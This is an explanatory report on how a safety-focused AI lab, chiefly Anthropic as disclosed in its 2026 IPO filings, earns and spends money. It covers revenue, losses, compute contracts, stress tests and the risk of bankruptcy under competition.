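# How a safety-focused AI lab pays its way: payroll, fundraising and the risk of bankruptcy under competition

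## How a frontier AI lab earns and spends money

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains some of the most capable AI models in existence. This report uses "safety-focused lab" for those that say their purpose is to develop AI safely, without endorsing that claim. Of these labs, Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, has the most detailed public accounts. Former researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

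A safety-focused AI lab needs a lot of money because it has chosen to build the models whose risks it wants to study and reduce. Each model takes a vast amount of compute (chips, data centres and electricity) before it earns anything, and then more compute to serve customers. Customers' payments and investors' money fund the next model. R&D World quotes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, as calling AI a "very capital-intensive business".

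Anthropic disclosed its finances on 26 October 2026, when it filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for a planned stock market listing. The prospectus covered the period to the end of June, and an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. The amendment's interim figures are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). They replace some numbers published earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, relayed third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted margin of 11%, but Anthropic later reported $16.956 billion and 15%.

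### Revenue and run rate

Revenue is the value of what a company has sold and delivered in a period. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. In the first six months of 2026, it was $16.286 billion.

About 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage charges and 21% from subscriptions, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. Usage is charged per token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells for complex work, costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. A customer who gives Claude longer jobs therefore pays more without signing a new contract, and can cut spending just as easily. Five customers supplied about a quarter of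 the revenue. At the end of September, Anthropic had contracts for $13.8 billion of future sales, less than its sales in the preceding three months.

Anthropic's reported revenue is somewhat larger than the money it keeps, because it includes the cut taken by cloud platforms that resell Claude. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic records that cut as a sales and marketing expense. A lab that subtracted the cut first would report lower revenue from the same sales.

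Run rate, the figure that tends to make headlines, is the revenue of a short recent period, often a month, scaled up to a year. In *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), Axios gave the figure for August, and Sacra estimates $80 billion for the end of October. Yet in the twelve months to 30 September Anthropic booked about $35.3 billion (the nine-month total of $33.2 billion plus the last quarter of 2025). Both figures can be accurate, because revenue was growing so fast that the latest month was far above the average. But a run rate matches a year's revenue only if the latest month is repeated twelve times, and most customers pay by usage, so they have no obligation to keep spending at that level. Anthropic left its own run-rate figure blank in the November amendment.

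Anthropic's revenue rose about 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only about 47% from the second to the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter sales by about $600 million. Growth of 47% in three months is still extraordinary for a company of this size, and one slower quarter is weak evidence of saturation. The slowdown still matters because Anthropic's costs follow a plan it made long before it knew the quarter's revenue.

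### The operating result

The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business. The net result also accounts for financing items and tax. At Anthropic, the gap between the two has grown very large.

| Period | Revenue ($bn) | Operating result ($bn) | Net result ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.04 | −0.55 | −1.53 |
| 2024 | 0.39 | −2.98 | −8.31 |
| 2025 | 4.59 | −8.06 | −41.97 |
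| First quarter 2026 | 4.73 | −1.67 | −14.4 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 11.56 | +0.97 | −66.3 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 16.96 | −0.57 | −23.3 |

The annual figures come from Financial Express, and the second- and third-quarter figures come from its *Anthropic revised S-1*. The two first-quarter results are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures. The 2025 operating loss includes $1.5 billion to settle Bartz, a copyright suit by authors.

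Compute is the largest cost. It came to a little over $7.3 billion in 2025, according to the German article *Anthropic-Aktie kommt*, and to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. Only about $2.38 billion of that half-year total went to running Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access took at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training new models, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The last two figures are estimates because Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose the split.

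Anthropic's paying customers comfortably cover the cost of serving them. Out of every dollar of first-half revenue, the company kept about 85 cents after serving costs, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After partner fees and marketing as well, it kept 66 cents, up from 2. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, similarly estimated the margin on serving one model, Opus 4.8, at above 85%, according to R&D World. Part of the improvement may be due to scarcity, since Anthropic had more demand than compute throughout the period, and a company that cannot get enough chips runs the ones it has at full load.

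Other costs, mainly research compute, followed by staff and the partners' cut, turned that surplus into a small operating loss of $693 million for the half. Anthropic lost about $1.67 billion in the first quarter, then made $974 million in the second, its first operating profit.

In the third quarter Anthropic slipped back to an operating loss of $567 million. It attributes the loss to $5.0 billion of compute rented on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under its multi-year ones, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, but compute still took a larger share of revenue. Compute cost $9.863 billion in the quarter, more than in the whole first half, and about half of that was for short-term contracts. Revenue per dollar of compute fell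 from $2.08 to $1.72. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes the donation charges and stock-based pay (pay in shares, which uses no cash when the company grants it), fell from 19% to 15%.

### Why an $80.7 billion loss cost so little cash

Anthropic reported an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.748 billion in the first half of 2026. Revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments accounted for $72.388 billion of the difference.

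A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that will convert into 100 million shares, each worth $10 on the day of the loan. If the share price rises to $50, the company owes shares worth $5 billion. If it carries the note at its current value, it must then record the extra $4 billion as a loss, although it has paid out no cash. When the note converts, the debt disappears and the lender becomes a shareholder.

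Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* explains that Amazon and Google had financed Anthropic with billions of dollars of such notes. Amazon alone held $6.2 billion of convertible debt, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing*. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $965 billion in May. This increase made the notes more valuable, and the resulting charge is why the only quarter in the table with an operating profit also has the largest net loss. Anthropic recorded another $21.9 billion charge the next quarter, so the revaluation was not the one-time charge Muppidi and Hirsch call it. Such charges recur as long as the notes are outstanding and the shares keep rising.

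Mowshowitz dismisses the $80 billion expense as the effect of a rising share price on notes that are "already de facto converted". That is nearly right as far as the company's cash goes, but the earlier shareholders do bear a cost. The noteholders receive shares worth far more than the money they lent, which shrinks everyone else's stake in the company.

The revaluation doesn't explain all of Anthropic's half-year net loss. Excluding it leaves a loss of $8.36 billion, about twelve times the operating loss of $693 million. Like the revaluation, the $7.7 billion difference falls below the operating line, where companies book financing costs and tax. It would be larger without the more than $1 billion of interest that Anthropic earned on its cash. The $8.36 billion is therefore not a measure of the loss from running the business, which is the operating loss, or of cash burn, since cash flow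 was positive.

### Cash flow, burn, runway and insolvency

Anthropic's operating cash flow, the cash it receives from customers minus the cash it spends running the business, was positive by $6.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and negative by $2 billion a year earlier, according to Sacra. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the same nine months of 2026. Stock-based pay and the donation charges, which use no cash, account for about $5.4 billion of the $7.9 billion difference between the two 2026 figures. The rest is probably a mixture of interest received, depreciation of equipment bought earlier, and the lag between bills and their payment.

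Cash burn is the amount by which cash paid out exceeds cash received from the business. By operating cash flow, Anthropic burned about $2 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026. However, accountants count purchases of equipment and buildings as investment, so operating cash flow can understate the cash burn of a lab that builds its own data centres. The third-quarter figures show some sign of this. Operations brought in roughly $2.7 billion (the nine-month figure less the $3.9 billion that Mowshowitz gives for the first half), yet cash and short-term investments rose only from $131.7 billion to $131.9 billion. About $2.5 billion, net of any new funding, therefore went to something other than operations.

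Runway is how long a company's cash will last at its current burn. It isn't a useful measure for a company with no burn, whose cash would last forever. If Anthropic had lost every customer on 1 October 2026 and kept spending at its third-quarter rate, about $14.4 billion a quarter excluding non-cash charges, its $131.9 billion would have lasted about nine quarters. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash at the end of June.

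A company is insolvent when it can't pay its debts as they fall due, or when it owes more than its assets are worth; bankruptcy is the court process that may follow. In September 2026 Anthropic was nowhere near insolvent by the first test, even though Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* reports that $70 billion of compute and infrastructure spending was due within twelve months. The second test is harder to apply to a company with convertible notes, because a rising share price increases the debts on its balance sheet and can make the company look weaker when investors think it is doing well.

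### Profitable models, loss-making company

Long before these accounts appeared, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered people who saw only losses. In 2025, on *Cheeky Pint*, the podcast of John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, he gave a deliberately simplified example. A lab trains a model in 2023 for $100 million, and the model earns $200 million in 2024. That year the lab also trains a successor for $1 billion, which earns $2 billion in 2025. In 2025 the lab spends $10 billion on the next model.

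| Year | Revenue from the last model | Training of the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The company's losses grow each year, even though every model that has reached the market has earned twice what it cost. Amodei suggested thinking of each model as a separate company. The first two made a profit, and the losses come from founding a new and much bigger company each year.

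Let *C* be the cost of training the model now on sale, *r* its revenue as a multiple of *C*, *m* the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, and *g* the next model's training cost as a multiple of *C*. The company's profit for the year is *C* × (*m* × *r* − *g*). A model repays its training cost when *m* × *r* is above 1, but the company makes a profit only when *m* × *r* is above *g*. In the example, *r* is 2, *g* is 10 and serving customers costs nothing, so the company loses eight times the current model's training cost.

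Amodei acknowledged that serving the model also costs money, but assumed it would still make a profit. With revenue at twice the cost of training, that holds only if the lab keeps more than half of each dollar after serving costs. In the first half of 2025, just before he spoke, Anthropic kept 12 cents, so the $100 million model would have recovered only $24 million. By the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents, and the same model would have recovered $170 million, more than it cost to train.

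In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about $13.9 billion left after serving costs, compared with roughly $1.2 billion spent on training, research and internal compute a year earlier. That makes *m* × *r* about 11 or 12, while research and training compute grew about fivefold over the year. Because the first number is well above the second, the formula predicts that the company can nearly pay for its next models with what its current ones earn, and the operating result did come close to zero. This check is rough because it uses company totals and a one-year lag in place of real models, and it leaves out salaries, partner fees and marketing, which absorbed most of the surplus.

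The example also assumes that each model is on the market for a full year. If that fell to six months, revenue would only equal the cost of training, and any serving cost would make the model lose money. Anthropic's Opus line went through versions 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 in 2026, which suggests that models have short lives, though successive versions may share much of their training, which would make it unclear what counts as one model. A rival's release, whose timing the lab doesn't control, can also shorten a model's life.

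The most important assumption is about growth. By the end of 2025, the imaginary lab has spent $11.1 billion and taken in $2.2 billion. Its two finished models have made a combined profit of $1.1 billion, and it has spent $10 billion on a third that has yet to bring in any revenue. If the third model also earns twice its cost, the lab makes a $10 billion profit on it. If it earns half its cost, the lab loses $5 billion, more than four times the combined profit from the earlier models. The success of those models is weak evidence that the third will succeed, because it cost ten times as much as the second.

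Amodei attributes the losses to a choice to invest, but the lab has less of a choice if customers leave as soon as a better model appears. It could not then stop after a good model and collect the profit for long. Much of the training bill would be the cost of keeping the revenue it already has, and the 85-cent margin would overstate the lab's profitability by leaving that cost out. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of its research spending is of this kind, and perhaps nobody inside can either.

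### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. The writer Ed Zitron made its 2025 financial statement public, and the Financial Times verified it. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI recorded $13.07 billion in revenue and spent $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion; its net loss was $60.4 billion. Nearly half of its spending went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

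The two labs had similar operating losses that year. OpenAI lost $1.60 for every dollar of revenue and Anthropic lost $1.76, or $1.43 without the copyright settlement. A year later the gap was much wider. Press reports citing unnamed sources put OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at about $10 billion and its operating loss at about $13.5 billion, including stock-based pay. If they are right, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic lost $0.03. According to similar reports, OpenAI expects to burn about $45 billion in 2026. These figures are less reliable than Anthropic's because no one has signed them and no auditor has checked them, but only an enormous error would close the gap.

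Free users may explain some of it. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra, and OpenAI had begun testing ads on its free and cheapest tiers. Anthropic, by contrast, had concentrated on businesses that pay for what they use. Each answer to a free user uses compute and brings in no revenue unless an advertiser pays for it. At a burn rate of $45 billion a year, each $45 billion OpenAI raises lasts twelve months.

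## Compute contracts and how a growing lab can go bankrupt

A frontier lab has to decide how much compute to buy long before it knows how many customers it will have. Data centres take a year or two to build, and Anthropic bought much of its mid-2026 compute about 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic has ordered most of its future compute under take-or-pay contracts, which require it to pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it. Its customers have promised far less. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

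If a lab's sales fall by a third, it still owes the same amount for compute. Anthropic has tried to reduce this risk by offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. At the end of September, it had $13.8 billion of future sales under contract. Even if customers paid all of that within a year, it would cover only about a fifth of the compute and infrastructure spending due in the same year.

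A lab that orders too little compute must turn customers away or rent more at high prices on short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter. It can usually survive that mistake, but if it orders too much, it may owe money it doesn't have.

### Amodei's bankruptcy argument

Early in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying more compute. Amodei expected AI with the abilities of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within about one to three years, and Patel thought that anyone who believed this should want the biggest data centre available. Amodei replied that he was much less sure how soon the revenue would follow. He said it might take one or two years, or conceivably five.

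Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. At that pace it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A lab that trusted the trend would order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027, and would owe $5 trillion in total. If revenue then came to $800 billion, Amodei said, "there’s no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". He expected the same result if growth came a year late or was fivefold instead of tenfold.

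If revenue grew fivefold a year for two years, the lab would have $250 billion to pay a $1 trillion bill and would go bankrupt despite having grown 25-fold. If the growth it expected came a year late, it would have only $100 billion.

The $800 billion case is less convincing. A lab that had multiplied its revenue by 80 in two years might well find investors to cover a $200 billion gap for a year, and the gap exists only because the imaginary lab has promised all of its expected revenue to its compute suppliers. Later in the interview, Amodei used a less extreme example. A lab pays $100 billion a year for compute, uses half of it to serve customers who pay $150 billion, and trains new models on the other half. If the forecast is right, this lab makes $50 billion, and its revenue can fall a third below the forecast before it makes a loss. Amodei described Anthropic's margins as "the buffer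 between buying too much and buying too little". The risk of bankruptcy therefore depends on how much of its expected revenue a lab has already promised to suppliers.

In the gentler example, the lab uses any compute that customers don't use for research. It trains stronger models but loses money when demand is weak, while strong demand brings a profit and leaves less compute for research. Spare compute is useful to the lab, but it brings in no cash to pay the bill when it comes due.

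Patel objected that $1 trillion of compute would be worth much more than $300 billion of compute if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei conceded some advantage, but thought the competitor might go bankrupt before benefiting from it. They weighed the risks of falling behind and going bankrupt differently, and a simple model shows how each risk affects the best amount of compute to order.

### How much compute a lab should order

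Economists call this the newsvendor problem. A newsvendor buys papers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one, and can't return the leftovers. Let *c* be the cost of each unit of compute ordered, *p* the revenue from each unit sold, *D* the demand and *Q* the order. One more unit costs *c* for certain, but it earns *p* only if demand exceeds *Q*. It is worth ordering as long as *p* × P(*D* > *Q*) is greater than *c*. The best order is the point at which the two are equal, which gives

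P(*D* ≤ *Q*) = (*p* − *c*) / *p*

The right-hand side is the margin on a unit sold. A lab with a 50% margin should order enough compute for its median demand forecast. A lab with an 80% margin should order enough to meet demand in all but the highest fifth of outcomes, even though it will usually have compute left over.

Anthropic's margin depends on which costs are counted. After serving costs, it kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, which would justify a very large compute order. But if it has to spend on research to keep its customers, the margin should account for all compute. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned $1.72 in revenue per dollar of all compute, which gives a margin of 42% and an order slightly below the median forecast.

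This simple rule treats a loss of $100 billion as exactly twice as bad as a loss of $50 billion. For a lab with limited cash, the larger loss may be the end. Suppose the lab has cash *K*, and bankruptcy costs it a further fixed amount *B*. For a safety-focused lab, *B* might include losing control of its models as well as the usual legal costs and departures of staff. The lab goes bankrupt if its loss, *cQ* − *pD*, exceeds *K*, which happens when demand is below (*cQ* − *K*) / *p*. Every extra unit ordered raises that threshold. The condition for the best order becomes

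P(*D* ≤ *Q*) = (*p* − *c*) / *p* − (*B* × *c* / *p*²) × *f*((*cQ* − *K*) / *p*)

where *f* is the probability density of demand, here taken at the bankruptcy threshold. The subtracted term is never negative, so the risk of bankruptcy can only lower the best order. More cash moves the threshold down, usually to levels of demand that are less likely, and lets the lab order more.

Competition works in the opposite direction. A customer whom the lab turns away may go to a rival and stay there. If each unit of unmet demand also costs *s* in future profit, the simple rule becomes

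P(*D* ≤ *Q*) = (*p* + *s* − *c*) / (*p* + *s*)

which is higher for any positive *s*. The loss *s* is greatest when rivals have spare compute, because they can take the customer at once.

This example uses invented numbers. A unit of compute costs $1 billion and brings in $2 billion if the lab sells it. The lab has $10 billion in cash. Demand has a 30% chance of being 40 units, a 40% chance of being 100 and a 30% chance of being 200. Bankruptcy costs an extra $50 billion, and each unit of unmet demand costs $2 billion in future profit. All results are in billions of dollars, and the last four columns are averages over the three levels of demand.

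| Units ordered | Demand 40 | Demand 100 | Demand 200 | Average profit | Less bankruptcy cost | Less lost customers | Less both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | −104 | −104 |
| 90 | −10 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 60 | −14 | −14 |
| 100 | −20 | 100 | 100 | 64 | 49 | 4 | −11 |
| 200 | −120 | 0 | 200 | 24 | 9 | 24 | 9 |

If only this year's profit matters, the lab should order 100 units. Once it counts the cost of bankruptcy, it should order 90, because its worst possible loss is then exactly the $10 billion it has. It gives up $4 billion of average profit to remove a 30% chance of bankruptcy. If it counts lost customers but not bankruptcy, it should order 200.

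With both costs included, the best order is still 200, even though the lab goes bankrupt three times in ten. An order of 90 would be better only if bankruptcy cost more than about $127 billion. Amodei told Patel he had the impression that some other companies "have not written down the spreadsheet". A rival that had written it down might still place the dangerous order if it was afraid enough of losing its customers. If several labs order enough compute for the strong forecast, they can't all win the customers that forecast assumes.

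If a lab can always rent more compute at short notice for a price *e*, which is above *c* but below *p*, running short costs it only *e* − *c* per unit. The rule then becomes P(*D* ≤ *Q*) = (*e* − *c*) / *e*. If short-term compute costs 50% more than compute ordered in advance, the lab should order only enough to cover the lowest third of outcomes and rent anything more it needs. This advice fails when every lab is short at the same time, because there may be nothing left to rent.

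### What Anthropic has ordered

In its amended filing of 2 November, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months of 30 September 2026, $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, and the rest between 2031 and 2045. Eight days later Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion and the amount due in the first year to $70.7 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

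The largest contracts are listed below, with amounts and terms from Tom's Hardware, except for Anthropic's minimum payment to Google, which Rijo reported Anthropic has since raised from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. TPUs are AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom's help. SpaceXAI is the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, and Nscale and Lambda rent out data centre capacity built on Nvidia chips.

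| Supplier | Amount ($bn) | Term | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | about 161.2 | five-year leases, more capacity from 2027 | only on a default |
| Google | at least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceXAI | up to 120.5 | into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending January and March 2027 |
| Amazon | at least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
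| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | November 2026 to May 2033 | serious breach, or capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | up to 44.6 | into 2033 | serious breach, or missed delivery or availability targets |
| Lambda | about 41.3 | into 2034 | $34.9bn of it if Lambda fails to secure its site in time |

These seven total about $644 billion, leaving roughly $252 billion for other contracts. Some of that is probably for long data centre leases, which would explain why payments run to 2045. For example, the data centre company TeraWulf has disclosed a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

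Two smaller totals circulated before November, and they count different things. Reuters reported the first, at least $518 billion, from a confidential draft of the prospectus (republished in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*). It covers Broadcom, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker AMD, whose listed amounts add up to $518.2 billion. About 80% of the total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, which matches the combined share of the first four partners.

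After the public filing in October, journalists added up the contracts it described. Muppidi and Hirsch cite the New York Times' total of up to $807 billion, and Tom's Hardware arrived at $782 billion to $807 billion. These totals include contracts with Nscale and Lambda, larger deals with SpaceXAI and Microsoft, and an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for TPUs that suppliers would deliver between 2028 and 2031.

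Anthropic's total of $895.4 billion leaves out those later TPUs. According to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, the total excludes $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under arrangements with no fixed amount. These probably also include the AMD deal of $20 billion or more. Anthropic's total therefore omits up to $170 billion that the journalists had counted and includes roughly $252 billion of contracts missing from their lists, so the figures don't show that commitments grew by $377 billion between September and November.

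### A stress test

Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash on 30 September to pay these bills. Anthropic (2026) put the gross proceeds from its November listing and a simultaneous sale of shares to suppliers at about $117.6 billion. Together these come to about $249 billion before fees, or $237 billion without the extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy.

Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. It spreads the cost of each contract evenly over its term, except for SpaceXAI's, which it counts at the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month. SpaceXAI accounts for about $37 billion of the total, Broadcom for $32 billion, Google for $16 billion, Amazon for $11 billion and Microsoft for $7 billion.

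The test starts from Anthropic's annual revenue run rate of about $81 billion at the end of October, as given in Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica*. Cash costs other than compute were running at about $18 billion a year in the third quarter. The test uses $20 billion a year for these costs, or $40 billion if revenue doubles.

| Scenario | Revenue | Five contracts | Other costs | Cash flow | How long $249bn lasts | Cash flow without SpaceXAI | How long $249bn lasts without SpaceXAI |
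|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues, revenue doubles | 162 | 103 | 40 | +19 | no burn | +56 | no burn |
| Growth stops | 81 | 103 | 20 | −42 | about 6 years | −5 | decades |
| Growth reverses, revenue halves | 40 | 103 | 20 | −83 | 3 years | −46 | over 5 years |

If other costs stay at about a quarter of revenue, Anthropic needs around $137 billion in annual revenue to break even on these contracts, about 70% more than its October run rate. The run rate rose by $10 billion in October alone, and at that pace it would reach break-even in about six more months.

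The table counts the full $103 billion a year, which Anthropic doesn't yet owe, and leaves out every smaller contract. Anthropic's own timetable covers all its contracts, with $69.8 billion to pay in the first year and about $378 billion over the following 39 months, or $116 billion a year. If revenue stayed at $81 billion, Anthropic would burn $9 billion in the first year and $55 billion a year after that, and would still have about $60 billion at the end of 2030. Payments on its existing contracts then fall to an average of about $30 billion a year, which it could easily afford. If revenue halved, the cash would run out towards the end of 2029.

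On these assumptions, Anthropic could pay for every contract it has signed even if it never grew again. But it would have to sign no new ones for four years and still keep its customers. A lab that stopped buying compute while its rivals trained better models would probably lose customers, which would move it from the middle row of the table to the bottom one. If it kept buying compute to keep them, its bills would rise above those in the test, and it would need new investors just after its growth had disappointed the existing ones.

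Anthropic could also borrow. It had about $15 billion of unused bank credit on 30 September. Under a deal from March 2026, it can pay some of its lease bills by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses revenue targets in the agreement, which is when it would most need the help, the rate rises to 13% and the holder may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, so that $85 of debt buys $100 of shares.

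### Bills that Anthropic could delay, cancel or pass on

Half of the $895.4 billion isn't due until after 2030. Anthropic generally pays as capacity becomes available, so when a supplier finishes a data centre late, the bills for it start late too. AMD's first chips arrive in 2027, along with more of Broadcom's.

About $213.8 billion of the total, or nearly a quarter, carries termination rights or depends on conditions such as financing, facilities and regulatory approvals, according to Infobae. The right to leave the SpaceXAI contract is the most useful of these exits because, in the stress test, using it would nearly balance the books of a lab that had stopped growing.

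If Anthropic can't leave a contract, it might look for someone to take over the capacity, where the terms allow it. This would be easier with Nvidia chips, which many companies know how to use. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs are riskier to lease again because they suit a narrower range of users, according to UA.News. But most of Anthropic's Nvidia capacity is in the contracts that are easiest to leave, while its TPU contracts are hard to leave or pass on.

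The resale price would also depend on why Anthropic had compute to spare. If it had lost customers to OpenAI, then OpenAI would need more compute and might pay close to full price. If businesses everywhere were spending less on AI, every lab would be trying to sell spare compute at the same time. Resale would help least in an industry-wide slump, when investors are also hardest to find.

### What suppliers and lenders stand to lose

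Anthropic's suppliers have taken on some of the risk that it can't pay. In October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will spend $63 billion on Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can sell the equipment. Broadcom has promised to make up the difference if the sale brings in less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount.

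Suppose $40 billion is outstanding and the equipment sells for $15 billion. The guarantee ensures that the lenders recover 72.5% of the debt, or $29 billion, so Broadcom pays the $14 billion that the sale doesn't cover and the lenders lose the remaining $11 billion. Broadcom could owe at most about $43 billion under this deal. Cape Fear Advisors describes an earlier company of the same kind, with about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom had guaranteed $29 billion.

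In Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026), Veni Dhir of ADP Ventures called the infrastructure companies the "biggest guaranteed winners" of Anthropic's spending. That description doesn't fit Broadcom well, because Broadcom gave the guarantee and could have to pay if the borrower doesn't. The financial analyst Gil Luria thinks Broadcom needs such arrangements to compete with Nvidia, which also backs the financing of some large customers. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, notes that the guarantees may protect each lender while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

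These losses would give Anthropic some protection, because a supplier facing a $43 billion payment has good reason to accept smaller or later payments from its customer rather than let it go bankrupt. But guarantees also make lenders more willing to finance an order they would otherwise have thought too large.

Suppliers can fail too. Lambda still has to secure a site for most of the capacity it has promised, and other contracts depend on the supplier raising money. If a supplier couldn't deliver, Anthropic wouldn't have to pay, but it would lose the compute and might have to replace it at short-term prices.

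### Suppliers that are also competitors

Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, resell Claude, own shares in Anthropic and develop competing models. According to CNA, Anthropic acknowledged in its draft prospectus that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Such a supplier could favour its own models when compute is short, or demand a higher price to renew a contract.

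Google's position is the strongest. The leases from Broadcom are for TPUs, so the two largest contracts in the table both rely on chips that Google designs. They make up about 44% of the $644 billion, and the TPUs planned for 2028 to 2031 would add to that.

SpaceXAI has less at stake but could act sooner, because either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice once the initial periods are over. At full delivery Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month, almost as much as its average monthly spending on all compute in the third quarter. Anthropic could use the notice clause to leave the contract in a downturn, but SpaceXAI, a competitor, could also use it to take away a large part of Anthropic's compute in a boom.

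There is little sign so far that any of these companies wants to withhold compute from Anthropic. A supplier that did so would lose one of its largest customers and reduce the value of its own shares in Anthropic. The binding minimums also give Anthropic some assurance of supply, since they commit the supplier as well as the buyer. The flexible contract with SpaceXAI carries more risk of a sudden cut-off but less risk of bankruptcy than the inflexible ones. Anthropic can't reduce both risks at once without paying for spare capacity.

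Instead it tries to spread its dependence. It has built software that moves work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. Under a strategy called Anthropic Direct, it is also starting to lease compute in data centres where companies that don't build rival models provide the land and power and run the site, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. This gives Anthropic more control, but it means more long leases in its own name. Its chip suppliers also still share a risk, because most of the world's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, as Anthropic warned in passages quoted by Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

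### The case that the danger is small

So far Anthropic has mostly made the opposite mistake, buying too little compute. In late 2025 it was running out because Claude Code, its programming tool, had become so popular. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* describes how the company then signed dozens of contracts and looked into converting old coal plants. Tom Brown, who runs compute at Anthropic, called the shortage "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress" in September 2026.

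Existing customers have also stayed and spent more. By the end of September, those who had been with Anthropic for a year were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, by the measure Rijo reports. The tenfold growth that Amodei had refused to bet on in January more or less happened. His $10 billion had become $81 billion with two months of the year left. Mowshowitz thinks even $800 billion of compute won't be enough, and notes that Anthropic still has most of the money it has ever raised.

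The plans for 2027 don't look reckless either. Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of compute this year and aims to double that next year, according to the same Indian Express article. Amodei told Patel that a gigawatt costs roughly $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so seven gigawatts would cost $70 billion to $105 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow by about 19% a quarter to keep pace with a doubling of compute, and it grew by 47% even in the slow third quarter.

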